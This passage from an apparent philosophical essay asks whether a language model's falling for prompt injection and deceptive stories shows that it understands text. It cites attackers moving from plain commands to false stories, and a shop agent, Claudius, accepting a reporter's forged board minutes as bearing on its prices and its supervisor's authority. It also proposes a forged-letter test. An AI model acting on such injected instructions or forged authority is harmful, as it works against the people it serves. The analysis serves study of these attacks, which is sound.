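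Even someone who understands perfectly can make mistakes when every message reaches her through a single channel. An office temp who gets all her messages on identical typed slips through a slot in the door will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions because she can't tell them from her employer's. She would still hesitate if she had agreed to write a holiday message and the next slip told her to submit her employer's resignation. The single channel explains why an agent might follow a plausible instruction in an email, but it doesn't fully explain why one would submit a resignation letter.

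David C also says that a model doesn't understand text as a person does. He gives this as part of the reason models are vulnerable, but he doesn't treat their vulnerability as proof of the difference. His comparison with a deputy wouldn't support such a proof, because a confused deputy can be an ordinary program that nobody thinks understands anything, and a human assistant who receives unmarked slips can be confused in much the same way.

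### Whether only a system that understands can be deceived

The opposite inference is that being deceived shows understanding. A lie works only if it means something to its target, which is why claiming to own a padlock does not open it. On this view, a model that falls for a false story must have understood it.

Being fooled does not require understanding. A vending machine may accept a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, and a mother turkey described by Cialdini sheltered a stuffed polecat that played the sound of her chicks. Both responded to a false signal without grasping any claim. A language model could respond to the words "I am a doctor" in a similar way, because in its training text those words often come before detailed medical information.

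But some lies work only on a target that can follow them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good forged letter of authority would fool 60 per cent of clerks who understand such letters but only 10 per cent of people who don't. Being fooled would then cut the odds that someone doesn't understand such letters to a sixth. Whether a failure counts for or against understanding therefore depends on the deception. A clerk who accepts the forgery has probably followed what it says, but one who hands over money to any stranger who asks probably hasn't understood the job.

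OpenAI's account of how attacks changed gives the idea some support. If plain commands stopped working as models improved and attackers turned to deceptive stories, the newer models may have been responding more to what a message claims. The company's expectation about a maximally intelligent model adds a later stage, at which the model understands the story and also sees through it. William McGuire's theory of persuasion similarly holds that a complicated message works best on people of middling ability. However, attackers may have turned to stories simply because developers had trained models to ignore the familiar commands.

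Drawing further conclusions from the lie would be better evidence that a deceived model understands. When the shop agent Claudius accepted a reporter's forged board minutes, it treated them as relevant both to its prices and to its supervisor's authority. A sceptic could reply that the model was only predicting what usually follows such minutes in business writing. The disagreement is then about whether predicting that well amounts to understanding, which the deception can't settle.

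Researchers could at least test whether a model responds to the content of a lie or only to its style. They could show it two forged letters written in the same official style, one authorising a son to withdraw money from his mother's account and the other authorising him only to collect her post. A model that pays out equally often for both is responding to their style. If it pays out only for the letter about the account, it has understood what the letter permits, even though it was wrong to believe it.
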